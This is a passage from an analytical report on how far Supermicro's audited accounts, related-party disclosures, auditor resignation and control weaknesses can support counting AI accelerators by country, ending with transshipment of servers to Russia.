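A company can also have close ties to a customer that doesn't meet the accounting definition of a related party. Hindenburg objected that Supermicro had not disclosed its investment in Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs and buys Supermicro servers. Supermicro now reports a $92.5 million stake in a company that subleases a California data center from it, and its list of contracts identifies this tenant as Lambda. Supermicro has concluded that the tenant is not a related party, and that the stake and the lease are separate from its sales to the tenant. Lambda probably matters more to a count of accelerators than all the family firms together, because its business is renting them out. An agreement that relied on vendors' records could therefore require vendors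 to disclose any customer in which they hold a stake.

### A joint venture in China

Supermicro also owns 30 percent of a Chinese joint venture, which makes the venture a related party even though no relative of Charles Liang runs it. Supermicro's annual reports call it only the "Corporate Venture". Hindenburg Research identified it as Fiberhome Supermicro Information Technologies and said the other 70 percent belongs to Fiberhome Telecommunication Technologies, a Chinese state-controlled company.

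In 2020 the United States put Fiberhome on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organizations, for complicity in abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Supermicro kept selling to the venture, and reports sales of $51.2 million in fiscal 2021, $121.0 million in fiscal 2022 and $24.2 million in fiscal 2023. These add up to the $196.4 million that Hindenburg cited, and sales in the next two years bring the total to $229.2 million. Sales fell by four-fifths in fiscal 2023, the year the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but the totals don't show whether the restrictions caused the fall or how many accelerators, if any, the sales included.

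Supermicro says the venture "is not itself a restricted party" and complies with the restrictions. This argument is plausible, because in those years a listing did not automatically extend to a company's subsidiaries, and Hindenburg cites no regulator's finding against the sales. But Supermicro's lenders amended their credit agreement in 2022 to bar the company from using the loans to invest in the venture or directly support it.

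These entries may be good enough for counting chips in China, since they name a real buyer in the right country, but they do not identify the end user. Hindenburg found a November 2021 notice awarding the venture a contract to supply server equipment to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state paramilitary organization already under US sanctions. Hindenburg could not find out what the equipment was or what it cost, so the notice doesn't establish that any of it came from Supermicro.

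Supermicro does have one reason to track the venture's unsold stock. Because it owns part of the venture, accounting rules require it to cancel its share of the profit on goods the venture has not yet resold. Ordinary sales to a customer require no such adjustment. In 2025 Supermicro wrote off the investment and said the venture would be divested by June 2026, after which Supermicro would no longer need to track the stock for this purpose.

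## The auditor's resignation and the late annual report

An auditor can examine every contract between a company and firms owned by its chief executive's relatives if it knows which firms those are, but it has to ask to find out. US audit rules therefore require a company's managers to sign a letter stating, among other things, that they have named all related parties and handed over all financial records. Auditors call each statement in this letter a management representation and rely on it as part of their evidence.

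Ernst & Young (EY) resigned as Supermicro's auditor in October 2024. It wrote that it was resigning because it could no longer rely on statements from the company's managers or its audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts and deal with the auditor.

### Why an audit needs the managers' word

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards*, the chief executive and the finance chief normally sign the letter, and it has to be current on the date of the auditor's report. Among other things, they confirm that:

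- the auditor has had access to all financial records and to the minutes of board meetings
- no transactions are missing from the books
- the company has no side agreements, written or oral, that the auditor doesn't know about
- they have disclosed any fraud they know of or suspect, and any allegations of fraud from employees, former employees, analysts, regulators or short sellers

If a company's products or industry make hidden sales terms possible, the PCAOB suggests adding a statement that the managers have disclosed every right of return.

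The letter doesn't replace testing, and auditors must obtain it even when their tests have confirmed what it says about related parties. It also covers things that tests can hardly detect. An auditor can compare a recorded sale with the invoice, the shipping papers and the customer's payment, but none of those documents would show it if a salesperson had promised a distributor over the phone that it could return everything in August.

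A sale missing from the ledger is a similar problem. The auditor can check that each shipment in the shipping papers was recorded in the ledger, but only for shipments whose papers the company has handed over. Of the five questions a chip counter asks about a sales record, whether it is complete is therefore the one for which an audit relies most on what managers say.

If other evidence contradicts a representation by managers, the auditor must investigate and then reconsider whether it can trust them on other subjects. Managers and auditors may agree that many of the representations need not cover minor amounts, but no such threshold applies to handing over records or naming related parties. The PCAOB also warns that a deliberate misstatement by senior managers, even of a small sum, may indicate a wider problem with their integrity.

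When managers refuse to sign, the auditor cannot give an unqualified opinion, the conclusion that the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects. It would ordinarily decline to give any opinion or withdraw from the audit. The rule on refusals does not cover managers who are willing to sign but whom the auditor no longer believes. In practice the result is likely to be much the same, because the auditor cannot rely on the signature of someone it doubts.

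### From the first warning to the resignation

Supermicro's audit committee chose EY in March 2023 to audit fiscal 2024, which began that July. Deloitte, the previous auditor, was to finish its fiscal 2023 work first. The change looked routine, and Supermicro's *Form 8-K* (2023) reported no disagreements with Deloitte over accounting or the scope of its audits.

In late July 2024, a few weeks after the fiscal year ended, EY raised concerns with the audit committee about governance, transparency, the completeness of what the company had told EY, and internal control over financial reporting (the procedures meant to keep a company's accounts accurate). EY also warned that the annual report was at significant risk of being late, according to the company filing quoted in TipRanks' *Supermicro plunges after Ernst & Young resigns as registered public accountant*.

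Hindenburg Research published its report on August 27, about a month after EY's first doubts, so the report cannot have prompted them. EY could have known about Luong's lawsuit, which he filed in April.

On August 28 Supermicro announced that its annual report, due the next day, would be late. It said management needed more time to assess its internal controls, as reported in ABC News' *Super Micro Computer tumbles 25% on 10K reporting delay*. Two days later the company announced that its board had formed a special committee to look into information the audit committee had received. In its October filing, the company said the board had formed the committee in response to concerns EY raised in July.

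The special committee gave EY its interim findings on October 2, and EY resigned on October 24. The committee had not finished its review or obtained all the relevant information, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Super Micro Says Auditor Ernst & Young Resigned Amid Review* (2024). In a letter quoted in Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro*, EY cited information that had recently come to its attention. It said it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management" and could no longer carry out the audit in line with the law or its professional obligations.

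EY had also questioned whether Supermicro met the first two principles of the COSO framework, which American companies commonly use to judge their internal controls. The first is a commitment to integrity and ethical values, and the second is a board that oversees managers independently. According to Tech Monitor, EY doubted that the audit committee and the rest of the board were able and willing to act independently of the chief executive, Charles Liang, and other managers.

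Some of the letter's harshest phrases closely follow an SEC disclosure rule. When an auditor leaves, the company must disclose certain warnings the auditor gave. A version of the rule for small companies, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008), lists an auditor's unwillingness to rely on management's representations or to be associated with management's financial statements, in nearly the words EY used. The wording is therefore weak evidence of what EY had found, but it does show that EY put its objection in terms the company would have to make public. Intelligize called the resignation extraordinary, though it found a comparable one earlier that year at BorrowMoney.com, a Florida company.

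The published letter does not identify any misstated figure or improper sale. This was EY's first audit of Supermicro and it had never issued a report on the company's accounts, so it had no earlier opinion to withdraw. Supermicro disagreed with EY's decision to resign and did not expect to restate any results.

Supermicro disclosed the resignation on October 30, and its shares fell 33 percent that day (ABC News, *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*). Investors had reason to sell even if they thought the accounts were accurate, because a company without an auditor can't file an annual report, and Nasdaq had already delisted Supermicro once for failing to file.

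### The Special Committee's review

The Special Committee had one member, Susie Giordano, an attorney who joined the board in August 2024 to lead the committee. She had not overseen the accounts under review, but the board whose conduct was in question had appointed her. The law firm Cooley and the forensic accountants Secretariat Advisors carried out most of the investigation. According to Supermicro's *Form 8-K* (2024), they spent more than 11,500 hours on it, collected over nine million documents from 89 people and held 68 interviews.

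Supermicro published a summary of the committee's findings on December 2. The committee concluded that the evidence did not raise "substantial concerns" about the integrity of senior managers or the audit committee, their commitment to accurate accounts, the audit committee's independence, or the company's attitude to rehiring and financial reporting. It found no evidence of fraud or misconduct by managers or directors, and concluded that the facts did not support EY's resignation or the reasons EY gave for it.

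The committee reviewed Supermicro's decisions to rehire, as employees or contractors, nine people who had resigned after a 2017 internal investigation of sales practices. It judged the decisions reasonable, partly because the 2017 investigation had not found that any of the nine intended to misstate results. It also found that the "guardrails" Supermicro had set for the returning staff were not always in place or observed, and that some of the instructions were vague. The committee held the finance chief, David Weigand, primarily responsible for these lapses but found no bad faith. Weigand was also the chief compliance officer at the time, and the committee said this dual role had lasted longer than planned and had made the guardrails harder to monitor.

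Supermicro had also failed, in some cases, to tell its audit committee or its auditor promptly about people it had rehired or planned to rehire. In June 2024 it signed a consulting agreement with its former finance chief without telling EY beforehand. The following month, EY raised its concern about the completeness of communications. The published summary does not connect the two events, but an omission like this would give an auditor reason to wonder what else it hadn't been told. The finding deserves some weight because the review was otherwise favorable to the company.

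The committee examined 52 sales from April 2023 to June 2024, including two that EY had picked out. It compared orders, shipping documents and payments, read emails, and talked to accounting staff. It did not disagree with how Supermicro had recorded revenue from any of the sales, and it found no pattern of shipping incomplete products near the end of a quarter.

This is the best public evidence against the claim that Supermicro had resumed booking sales early. It covers the period when two of Hindenburg's interviewees, at Genesis Cloud and Crusoe, received faulty equipment. But it is barely relevant to Luong's allegations, because he went on leave in October 2022 and lost his job in the month the sample begins.

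If the committee had drawn its 52 sales at random and found no errors, the highest error rate still consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, would be

1 − 0.05^(1/52) ≈ 5.6 percent

The committee chose sales that looked risky, such as large sales, sales involving rehired staff, and sales with changed delivery dates. This is a better way to catch early booking than a random sample of 52, which would miss every bad sale 59 percent of the time if 1 sale in 100 were wrong. But it doesn't give an error rate for the thousands of other sales. The committee also chose only from recorded sales, so this test could not have found a sale that was missing from the books.

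EY had noted 11 export transactions, and the committee checked whether each complied with US law when the goods shipped. It relied partly on outside lawyers' work for Supermicro's own compliance program. It saw no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew that products might be diverted, and it concluded that the compliance program appeared reasonable. In 2026 prosecutors charged Liaw, who was a director during the review, over a diversion scheme that allegedly began around October 2023, which he denies. Whatever a court decides, the committee's finding of no evidence is limited by the scope of its targeted search on exports, which covered 34 people.

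**Related parties.** The committee concluded that Supermicro had either properly disclosed the firms Hindenburg named or had no duty to disclose them, with one exception. That firm became a related party during fiscal 2024 and would appear in the next annual report, a description that fits Leadtek.

The committee recommended a new finance chief with experience at a large public company, a chief accounting officer, a separate chief compliance officer, a general counsel and more in-house lawyers. It attributed the need for a new finance chief to the company's rapid growth, not to misconduct. The board accepted all the recommendations. It promoted Kenneth Cheung, the corporate controller since 2018, to chief accounting officer, and kept Weigand as finance chief until it could find a successor.

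### A new auditor and the Nasdaq deadlines

Quartz reported that Nasdaq had sent Supermicro a notice of non-compliance in September 2024 and given it until November 16 to submit a plan. In the meantime, Supermicro published preliminary results for the September quarter but missed the November 12 deadline for the full quarterly report.

On Monday, November 18, 2024, Supermicro (2024) announced that it had hired BDO as its auditor and sent Nasdaq its plan for filing the late reports. Nasdaq gave it until February 25, 2025, to file them, according to CFO Dive. By February the report for the December quarter was late too, and Nasdaq sent another notice on February 21.

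Supermicro filed all three reports on February 25, the last day allowed and 180 days after the annual report was due. It did not restate any earlier accounts. Also on February 25, it received Nasdaq's letter confirming that it was back in compliance, according to *Super Micro Computer, Inc. is in Compliance with the Nasdaq Filing Requirements* (2025), which the company published a day later.

BDO had 14 weeks to do the audit and, like EY, needed a signed letter from Supermicro's managers. Liang was still chief executive, so unless the company had replaced Weigand by then, the same two people who would have signed EY's letter probably signed the one BDO accepted.

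BDO started with some advantages. It could read the findings of a completed review, and it had a strong incentive to check carefully because it knew another firm had just resigned.

### "The auditor left, so the numbers were false"

EY resigned because it couldn't trust what people at Supermicro told it, which can happen even when a company's accounts are correct. Suppose all 1,000 sales in a ledger are real and properly dated, but the auditor learns that the finance chief didn't disclose a consultant's contract. The auditor may then doubt his statement that there are no side agreements. If it can't resolve that doubt, it can't sign the audit opinion, even though every figure is right.

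Auditors also have good reason to resign before they are sure that a client's accounts are false, because approving false accounts may bring lawsuits and lasting damage to their reputation, which is worse than losing one client. EY could have decided that the risk was too high without proof of a new misstatement, since Supermicro had settled an accounting case with the SEC four years earlier and had since rehired people from that period.

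The resignation is still evidence, and some invented numbers show roughly how much it could be worth. Suppose that 5 in 100 companies have materially false accounts, and that an auditor is 20 times as likely to resign in this way from one of them as from a company with sound accounts. After such a resignation, the chance that the accounts are false is

(5 × 20) / (5 × 20 + 95) ≈ 51 percent

That is ten times the original suspicion, but still only about a 50% chance. Someone who thinks auditors rarely resign over anything except false figures would use a multiplier larger than 20. In Supermicro's case, a smaller one may be fairer, because EY's stated concerns were about governance and communication.

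### "Nothing was restated, so the auditor was wrong"

EY did not say in its published letter that particular figures were false, so Supermicro's later filings do not contradict the letter. Later findings supported some of the concerns EY did raise. The Special Committee confirmed that Supermicro had not always kept its auditor informed, and it recommended changes to the finance and compliance functions. Supermicro reported in August 2025 that its internal controls were not effective. But the Special Committee rejected EY's doubts about the audit committee's independence and the managers' integrity, and EY has not publicly explained the basis for those doubts.

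EY and the committee discussed much of the same evidence but disagreed sharply, probably because they were answering different questions. The committee looked for evidence of misconduct and, finding none, reported no substantial concerns. EY needed enough confidence in the managers to put its name to their accounts. Under PCAOB rules, auditors may assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, so a lack of proof against them was not enough for EY to continue. The committee may have been right to find no fraud and EY right to resign, but it is also possible that EY overreacted or that the committee missed something.

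"No restatement" is also narrower than it sounds, because it covers only accounts Supermicro had already filed, for the first three quarters of fiscal 2024 and earlier years. The fiscal 2024 annual report could not be restated because Supermicro had not yet filed it. Companies also restate only errors large enough to matter to investors, and a smaller error could still involve many chips.

The clean outcome should still lower the suspicion that EY's exit created. Continuing with invented numbers, suppose a new auditor would finish the job without a restatement at 90 percent of companies with sound accounts and at 30 percent of those with false ones. The 51 percent then falls to

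(100 × 0.3) / (100 × 0.3 + 95 × 0.9) ≈ 26 percent

This is half the earlier figure but still about five times the 5 percent before the resignation. A reader who thinks BDO would almost certainly have caught a material error could estimate a much lower figure.

### Counting chips without audited accounts

Suppose an agreement had required states to declare their accelerators as of December 31, 2024, and an inspector wanted to check one state's figure against Supermicro's records in January 2025. Supermicro's latest audited accounts ended in June 2023. Its quarterly sales had since grown from $2.18 billion to $5.31 billion, so no audited accounts covered a large part of the AI hardware it had ever sold.

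The resignation explains only part of that gap. BDO's audit, released in February 2025, covered the period only up to June 2024. Audited figures that included the second half of 2024 came with the fiscal 2025 report in August 2025, and they would not have come sooner if EY had stayed. An annual audit is a slow way to check a declaration, even when all reports are filed on time.

The inspector could have looked at what the company said about its own shipments. Tech Monitor reported that Supermicro announced in October 2024 that it was shipping more than 100,000 GPUs a quarter. In eight-GPU servers priced at $300,000 to $500,000 each, 100,000 GPUs would represent $3.75 billion to $6.25 billion of sales. Supermicro's total sales in the June quarter were $5.31 billion, so the claim is plausible only if the average server sold for less than about $425,000, many of the GPUs were cheaper models,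 or the claim refers to a later quarter with higher sales. This comparison could expose a large exaggeration, but both numbers come from Supermicro, and neither shows which countries the GPUs went to.

Individual sales documents would have been more useful. EY's resignation did not make invoices, air waybills and serial numbers false, and from December the Special Committee's review gave some assurance that the recorded sales it had checked were real. But the inspector lacked an independent firm willing to vouch for the records as a whole, including their completeness. The inspector would therefore have had to rely on records that Supermicro's managers didn't write, such as the customer's receiving report, the carrier's delivery record and the bank's record of payment.

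One of Supermicro's lenders also had to wait for audited accounts. According to Intelligize, a loan amendment that Supermicro disclosed on November 1 gave the company more time to deliver them but required it to keep at least $150 million in unrestricted cash at all times. The lender could check that balance without waiting for an audit opinion on the rest of the accounts.

For accelerators, the nearest equivalent is to compare what went into the factory with what came out:

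unexplained accelerators = received from suppliers − delivered in servers − still in stock − returned or scrapped

Suppose Nvidia's records show that a server maker with no accelerators in stock received 110,000 over six months. The server maker lists 90,000 delivered to customers and 1,000 returned to Nvidia, and inspectors count 16,000 in its warehouses. That leaves 3,000 unaccounted for. Nvidia can confirm the returns as well as its own shipments, and inspectors count the stock themselves, so only the delivery figure depends on the server maker's word. Inspectors could check a sample of the deliveries with the customers.

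This method would have worked in January 2025 as well as in any other month, if Nvidia and Supermicro had given inspectors access. It can reveal sales that a vendor left out of its books, which the committee's sample of 52 recorded sales could not. But the totals would still match if the server maker had listed the missing 3,000 as delivered to a front company.

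## What a clean audit opinion does and does not cover

In its first audit of Supermicro, for fiscal 2024, BDO found that the accounts followed US accounting principles but gave an adverse opinion on the company's internal controls, CFO Dive reported. BDO gave the same two opinions for fiscal 2025 and for fiscal 2026, the latter in the annual report that Supermicro filed on August 31, 2026.

Large companies listed in the United States need two audit opinions every year. One covers the financial statements, and accountants often call it "clean" if it is unqualified. The other covers whether internal control over financial reporting was effective on the last day of the fiscal year. An adverse opinion on internal control means the auditor concluded that it was not effective.

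Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, a single material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion. A material weakness is a flaw, or a combination of flaws, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or catch a material misstatement in time. Under the standard, a company can have a material weakness even when its accounts contain no material misstatement.

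A shop has the same problem if anyone can open its cash register. An accountant who checks the cash against the receipts and finds nothing missing can vouch for that evening's total and still report that the register needs a lock.

The auditor of a company with weak controls has to do more of this counting itself. If a company's software reliably blocks any invoice that has no matching shipment, the auditor can test the block and examine fewer invoices; otherwise it has to check more invoices and shipping papers. In its report for fiscal 2025, BDO wrote that it had considered the weaknesses when deciding which tests to run, when, and how extensively. It did not disclose how many sales it examined.

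BDO's extra work supports the published totals, but not every list Supermicro's systems can produce. An inspector who asks the company for a list of servers sold to one country is relying on the processes that BDO found ineffective, so the adverse opinion may be more relevant to the inspector than the clean one.

A former auditor told CFO Dive in May 2026 that a material weakness means "you can't depend on what's coming out of there." That is fair advice for anyone planning to use the company's output without testing it, but too strong for the audited totals, which BDO tested directly.

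Someone counting chips also needs several years of sales records, because accelerators sold in 2023 may still be running. BDO's report for fiscal 2025 covers that year and fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2023, BDO checked only the adjustments for a share split, and Deloitte's opinion still applies to the rest of that year's accounts. These opinions cover annual accounts in dollars, and neither firm has given an opinion on how many servers Supermicro has sold in total.

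### The material weaknesses

In its fiscal 2025 report, Supermicro listed four material weaknesses that were still open at the end of June 2025:

- **General IT controls.** For some systems behind its financial reports, the company had not properly identified, designed or introduced the basic controls, which include rules on who can use a system and who can change its software.
- **Segregation of duties.** Controls did not reliably keep conflicting tasks apart. A typical conflict is one employee being able both to create a customer account and to approve sales to it.
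- **Information the company produced.** Controls over the completeness and accuracy of this information were missing or undocumented, which affected several parts of the accounts.
- **Recording and disclosure.** The company lacked documented procedures for recording and disclosing items completely, accurately and on time, including new related-party transactions.

Supermicro believes it fixed a fifth weakness during fiscal 2025, involving manual journal entries, which staff type directly into the ledger. These entries can add revenue with no order or shipment behind it, so controls over who can make them are a basic safeguard against invented sales. The company introduced a standard approval policy and restricted who could post entries.

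Supermicro did not fix the weakness in information it produced until fiscal 2026. User access to financial systems was still a material weakness in the report filed in August 2026, although the company had begun redesigning its access rules more than a year earlier. It had also tightened its handling of privileged accounts and "firefighter" accounts, which give extra permissions in an emergency.

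The former auditor who spoke to CFO Dive found it "pretty surprising" that a weakness like this had lasted longer than a year. Supermicro's sales grew by 78 percent in fiscal 2026, which probably made the weakness harder to fix. The company also says a weakness stays open until the new controls have run long enough and management has concluded that they work.

The auditor judges controls as of a single date, so a company that fixes a control in spring can report it as effective on June 30 even if it failed for most of the year. Supermicro's repair of its information controls in fiscal 2026 is therefore a reason to trust the lists it produces now, but doesn't show that the lists it produced in 2024 were complete.

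### Relying on an exported sales list

Suppose an inspector asks Supermicro for a list of every eight-accelerator server it shipped to one country in fiscal 2025. An employee searches the sales database by country, date and product code, then exports the results to a spreadsheet. The company had introduced a new model with a new product code in March, and the employee forgets to include that code in the search. The list therefore omits 300 servers holding 2,400 accelerators.

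Every line on the spreadsheet is genuine, so the inspector could compare them all with invoices and air waybills and find no mistakes. To discover the servers missing from the spreadsheet, the inspector would have to start from other evidence, such as a carrier's delivery records, and check that each delivery is listed.

Weak controls over company-produced information make this kind of error more likely. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents American audit firms, explains that a control that uses a system-generated report depends partly on the controls over that report's accuracy and completeness. A sales manager who checks a list every month for suspicious buyers won't catch a buyer that the list leaves out.

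Auditors can use a sales list produced by the company, but *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, requires them to test either the list's accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over it. They must also check that the list is detailed enough for the audit's purpose. A list showing only customer, date and price may be enough to check revenue, but an inspector also needs serial numbers.

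An inspector can guard against omitted sales by asking for the whole company's sales list and filtering it independently. A list for one country may have no audited total to compare it with, but the full list for fiscal 2025 should add up to roughly the audited net sales of $21.97 billion. If it came to $21.80 billion, the missing $170 million could represent 2,700 to 4,500 accelerators at the prices assumed earlier for eight-accelerator servers. Accounting adjustments could explain some of the gap, but the inspector would know to ask about it.

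Weak access controls create a different risk, that the database itself is wrong. Someone with more access than the job requires could delete an order or change the customer's name or delivery address. The spreadsheet would then accurately reproduce a false record. Supermicro acknowledged in 2025 that its weaknesses could have increased the risk of unauthorized access and of people manipulating data, but it did not report that anyone had done so.

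Some of these changes wouldn't affect the accounts. If someone replaced the delivery country on 300 orders and left the prices alone, the sales list would still add up to $21.97 billion. A financial auditor might never notice, because revenue, profit and inventory would all be correct. But anyone using the list to count chips by country would put 2,400 accelerators in the wrong country.

Better access controls would not stop a salesperson who is allowed to enter delivery addresses from entering a false one. They would make it easier to find out who entered it, if the system kept a reliable log that salespeople couldn't edit.

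Inspectors could avoid some of these problems by getting delivery records straight from carriers. When a carrier's delivery record reaches auditors through the company in electronic form, the PCAOB's standard requires them to learn how the company received and stored it. They must then test whether the company changed it or test the controls that should prevent changes. But the PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to be experts in detecting forged documents. They have to do more work only if something suggests a document may not be authentic.

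### What an auditor tests about a sale

Auditors often divide the accuracy of recorded sales into five claims. The PCAOB uses broader categories, which put accuracy under "valuation or allocation" and classification under "presentation and disclosure", but it allows auditors to use other categories if those cover the same risks.

| Claim | What it means for a sale of servers | Which of the chip counter's questions it helps answer |
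|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The recorded sale took place | Did the item exist? Who bought it? |
| Completeness | The accounts leave out no sales | Is the list complete? |
| Accuracy | The recorded amount is right | None directly, though checking the amount may involve checking the quantity |
| Cutoff | The sale is in the right period | When did the vendor deliver it? |
| Classification | The sale is in the right account | None directly, though it separates hardware from services |

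None of these claims covers the question of where the item went after the sale.

In its main tests of Supermicro's fiscal 2025 revenue, BDO said it sampled sales and inspected the documents behind them, such as purchase orders, contracts, invoices and proof of shipment or delivery. These tests provide good evidence that recorded sales occurred and help identify the first buyer.

Proof of shipment is enough to support a sale under FOB shipping point terms, though it doesn't show that the server arrived. Supermicro also sends some products straight from its suppliers to customers, so an inspector comparing what enters and leaves its factories would also need the suppliers' shipping papers.

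BDO also examined a sample of credit memos, documents that reduce what a customer owes, for example after a return, to check whether Supermicro had recorded them in the right period. This could expose a return recorded too late, but a return that nobody recorded might have no credit memo to sample.

BDO's published description doesn't mention tracing shipping records back to the ledger to check that every sale was recorded. BDO may still have done so, because the description covers only its primary procedures for revenue. The PCAOB notes in its standard on controls that a company can generally overstate an account by no more than the amount recorded, while an understatement could be larger. If a ledger shows 1,000 servers sold to a country, at most 1,000 of those sales are false, but the ledger puts no limit on how many others are missing.

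Estimating the number of chips in stock from the value of inventory can give the wrong count even when the valuation is correct. Supermicro records inventory at its cost or at what the company expects to get for it after selling costs, whichever is lower. If 1,000 old accelerators cost $10,000 each and the company writes them down by 80 percent, their recorded value falls from $10 million to $2 million. Dividing $2 million by the original $10,000 gives 200 accelerators, though all 1,000 are still in the warehouse and may work perfectly well. BDO's special attention to inventory in fiscal 2025 concerned its dollar value, including the percentages that Supermicro used for write-downs.

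None of the five claims covers where the goods go later or who actually uses them. If a German company pays full price for 100 servers with eight accelerators each and sends them to another country two weeks after they arrive, the recorded sale still passes every test. An inspector who read that record as evidence of 800 accelerators in Germany would be wrong.

Supermicro has some contact with end users after a sale because it offers them limited warranties of 15 to 39 months. A repair request might show who operates a server and where. But an auditor examines warranties mainly to check whether the company has set aside enough money for repairs, and has little reason to compare the address on a repair request with the one on the original invoice.

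### The auditor's duty to look for illegal acts

Selling servers for diversion to a prohibited user may break export law, and auditors have duties concerning illegal acts. The PCAOB staff guide *Auditor Responsibilities for Detecting, Evaluating, and Making Communications About Illegal Acts* (2024) explains that an auditor's duty to search for a violation depends on how the violation affects the accounts.

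Some laws directly determine amounts in the accounts. A company that breaks tax law, for example, may record the wrong tax expense. Auditors must plan their work to get reasonable assurance of detecting material misstatements caused by such violations, just as they do for errors and fraud.

Other laws relate more to a company's operations, and violations affect the accounts only indirectly, for example through fines. Export controls appear to belong in this group, since revenue from a forbidden sale can be recorded at the correct amount. Auditors must be aware that such violations may have happened, and must investigate specifically if they come across information about a possible violation that could have a material indirect effect on the accounts.

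Federal law adds a duty that does not depend on size. If an auditor becomes aware of information suggesting any illegal act by the company, it must determine whether one is likely to have occurred. Auditing standards also require it to:

- find out what happened and how it affects the accounts, if possible by questioning managers senior to the people involved
- consult the company's lawyers or other specialists if managers can't show that no violation occurred
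- consider possible fines, penalties and damages, and whether the accounts disclose the effects properly
- make sure that the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential

The auditor must report a violation to the full board if the violation has a material effect, the company has not dealt with it properly, and this failure would lead the auditor to resign or depart from its standard report. If the company then fails to tell the SEC in time, the auditor must do so.

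Under the definition quoted by the Center for Audit Quality (2021), an employee's crime counts as the company's illegal act if the employee was acting on its behalf, but not if it was personal misconduct unrelated to the company's business. Prosecutors in the 2026 case charged two Supermicro employees over sales of the company's servers, so an auditor could hardly dismiss the allegations as unrelated. Supermicro stated that nobody had accused it of wrongdoing, but BDO had to assess the allegations whether or not the company was charged.

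BDO signed its fiscal 2025 opinions on August 28, 2025, almost seven months before the indictment. By then, Hindenburg Research's allegations and the Special Committee's review of export transactions had given it some reason to think about exports. Public information can trigger an auditor's duty to inquire. BDO hasn't published what it asked or concluded, so outsiders can't tell how well it carried out that duty.

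By the time of its fiscal 2026 opinions, BDO had specific accusations to assess. Liaw, one of the accused, denies the charges. He had been both a senior vice president and a director, so few people ranked high enough to question him. In August 2025, Supermicro still listed David Weigand as both finance chief and chief compliance officer, although the Special Committee had recommended separating the jobs. According to CFO Dive, the company appointed DeAnna Luna acting chief compliance officer after the indictment.

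BDO's clean opinion on the fiscal 2026 accounts implies that BDO was satisfied with how the accounts treated the matter, including possible penalties. It doesn't mean that BDO knew where the servers were or had concluded that nobody diverted them.

In June 2023 the PCAOB proposed widening this duty. Auditors would have to identify the laws whose violation could reasonably have a material effect on a company's accounts, then plan their work around the resulting risks. *A Return to Roots*, a PCAOB speech supporting the proposal, called the division between direct and indirect violations "outdated and hard-to-justify". Three years later the board had not adopted the change. For a server maker, the wider duty would probably include export law, but auditors would be looking for violations large enough to matter to the accounts, which could exclude a diversion of a few hundred accelerators.

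### Materiality in accelerators

An auditor does not try to find every error. It plans its work around materiality, the size above which an error would matter to the people using the accounts. A common rule of thumb puts this at 0.5 to 1 percent of revenue. For Supermicro's fiscal 2025 net sales, that is

0.005 × $21.97 billion ≈ $110 million

0.01 × $21.97 billion ≈ $220 million

BDO has not published the threshold it used, which may have been outside this range. Auditors of profitable companies often start from about 5 percent of pretax profit instead, which would have given roughly $61 million. They also consider the nature of an error, so a small illegal payment can be material if it could lead to a large fine or loss of business.

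At the server prices assumed earlier, $110 million represents about 1,800 to 2,900 accelerators, and $220 million represents about 3,500 to 5,900. The profit-based threshold corresponds to about 1,000 to 1,600.

These figures are not estimates of how many accelerators are missing from Supermicro's records. Auditors normally test to a limit below overall materiality because small errors can add up, and companies often correct the smaller errors that auditors find. But an unqualified opinion doesn't rule out errors of this size, and the materiality threshold applies to the whole company. If a country declared 3,000 accelerators but had another 3,000 that were missing from Supermicro's books, the omission might not be material to the company's accounts.

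The threshold also rises as a company grows:

| Fiscal year | Net sales | 0.5 to 1 percent of net sales | Equivalent in accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $14.99 billion | $75 million to $150 million | 1,200 to 4,000 |
| 2025 | $21.97 billion | $110 million to $220 million | 1,800 to 5,900 |
| 2026 | $39.06 billion | $195 million to $391 million | 3,100 to 10,400 |

With the same rule and prices, the number of accelerators below the threshold grew by a factor of about 2.6 in two years. Investors have little reason to object, because a $200 million error matters less to a company with $39 billion in sales than to one with $15 billion. But under an agreement that limits a country's accelerators, a vendor's higher sales don't justify a larger error. If Supermicro's books had left out sales just below the threshold in each of the three years, the omissions would have totaled 6,100 to 20,300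 accelerators.

Fixing every material weakness would not remove this limit, because auditors apply the same materiality threshold to controls as to the accounts. Supermicro could earn a clean opinion on both while its controls still allowed a few thousand accelerators to go unrecorded. For a stricter check, an agreement would have to set its own threshold in number of accelerators and require a different kind of audit.

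## Shipments to Russia that were not in the seller's books

An audit of a vendor's accounts does not test where its servers go after the first sale, and some of Supermicro's went to Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States required licenses for most computer equipment going there and generally denied them. Supermicro's *2023 Form 10-K* (2023) reported that the company had paused sales to Russia, Belarus and the restricted areas of Ukraine. A year later, Hindenburg Research alleged that shipments of Supermicro products to Russia had more than tripled since the invasion, apparently in breach of the US restrictions.

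### Three countries for one server

Suppose a trading company in Dubai orders a server from a vendor in Taiwan, has it delivered to a warehouse in Istanbul, and then sells it to a data center in Moscow. The vendor's invoice lists Turkey as the ship-to country. The vendor may assign the revenue to Turkey or the United Arab Emirates, because some companies go by the delivery address and others by the customer's billing address or headquarters. Unless someone tells the vendor about the sale to Moscow, Russia appears nowhere in its records.

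An inspector using the seller's ledger would place the server in the wrong country. The worldwide total would still be right, because the ledger would count one server too many in Turkey or the Emirates and one too few in Russia.

Transshipment means sending goods to their destination through a third country. It is an ordinary part of trade, but it can also hide a destination that the seller is not allowed to supply. The US government has named Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates, among others, as possible transshipment points for Russia.

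US law can take into account where goods go after the first country they are shipped to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Decision and Order* in a case about Iran explains that an export to a third country counts as an export to Iran if it is intended for transshipment there. An invoice doesn't record whether goods are intended for transshipment.

### Supermicro's ledger and the customs records

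Hindenburg Research quotes Supermicro as saying it had "not recorded revenue" from Russia since the day before the invasion. (Hindenburg gives the year as 2023, evidently a slip for 2022.) To test this claim, Hindenburg reviewed more than 45,000 import and export transactions from Tradesparq, a company that collects customs records from many countries.

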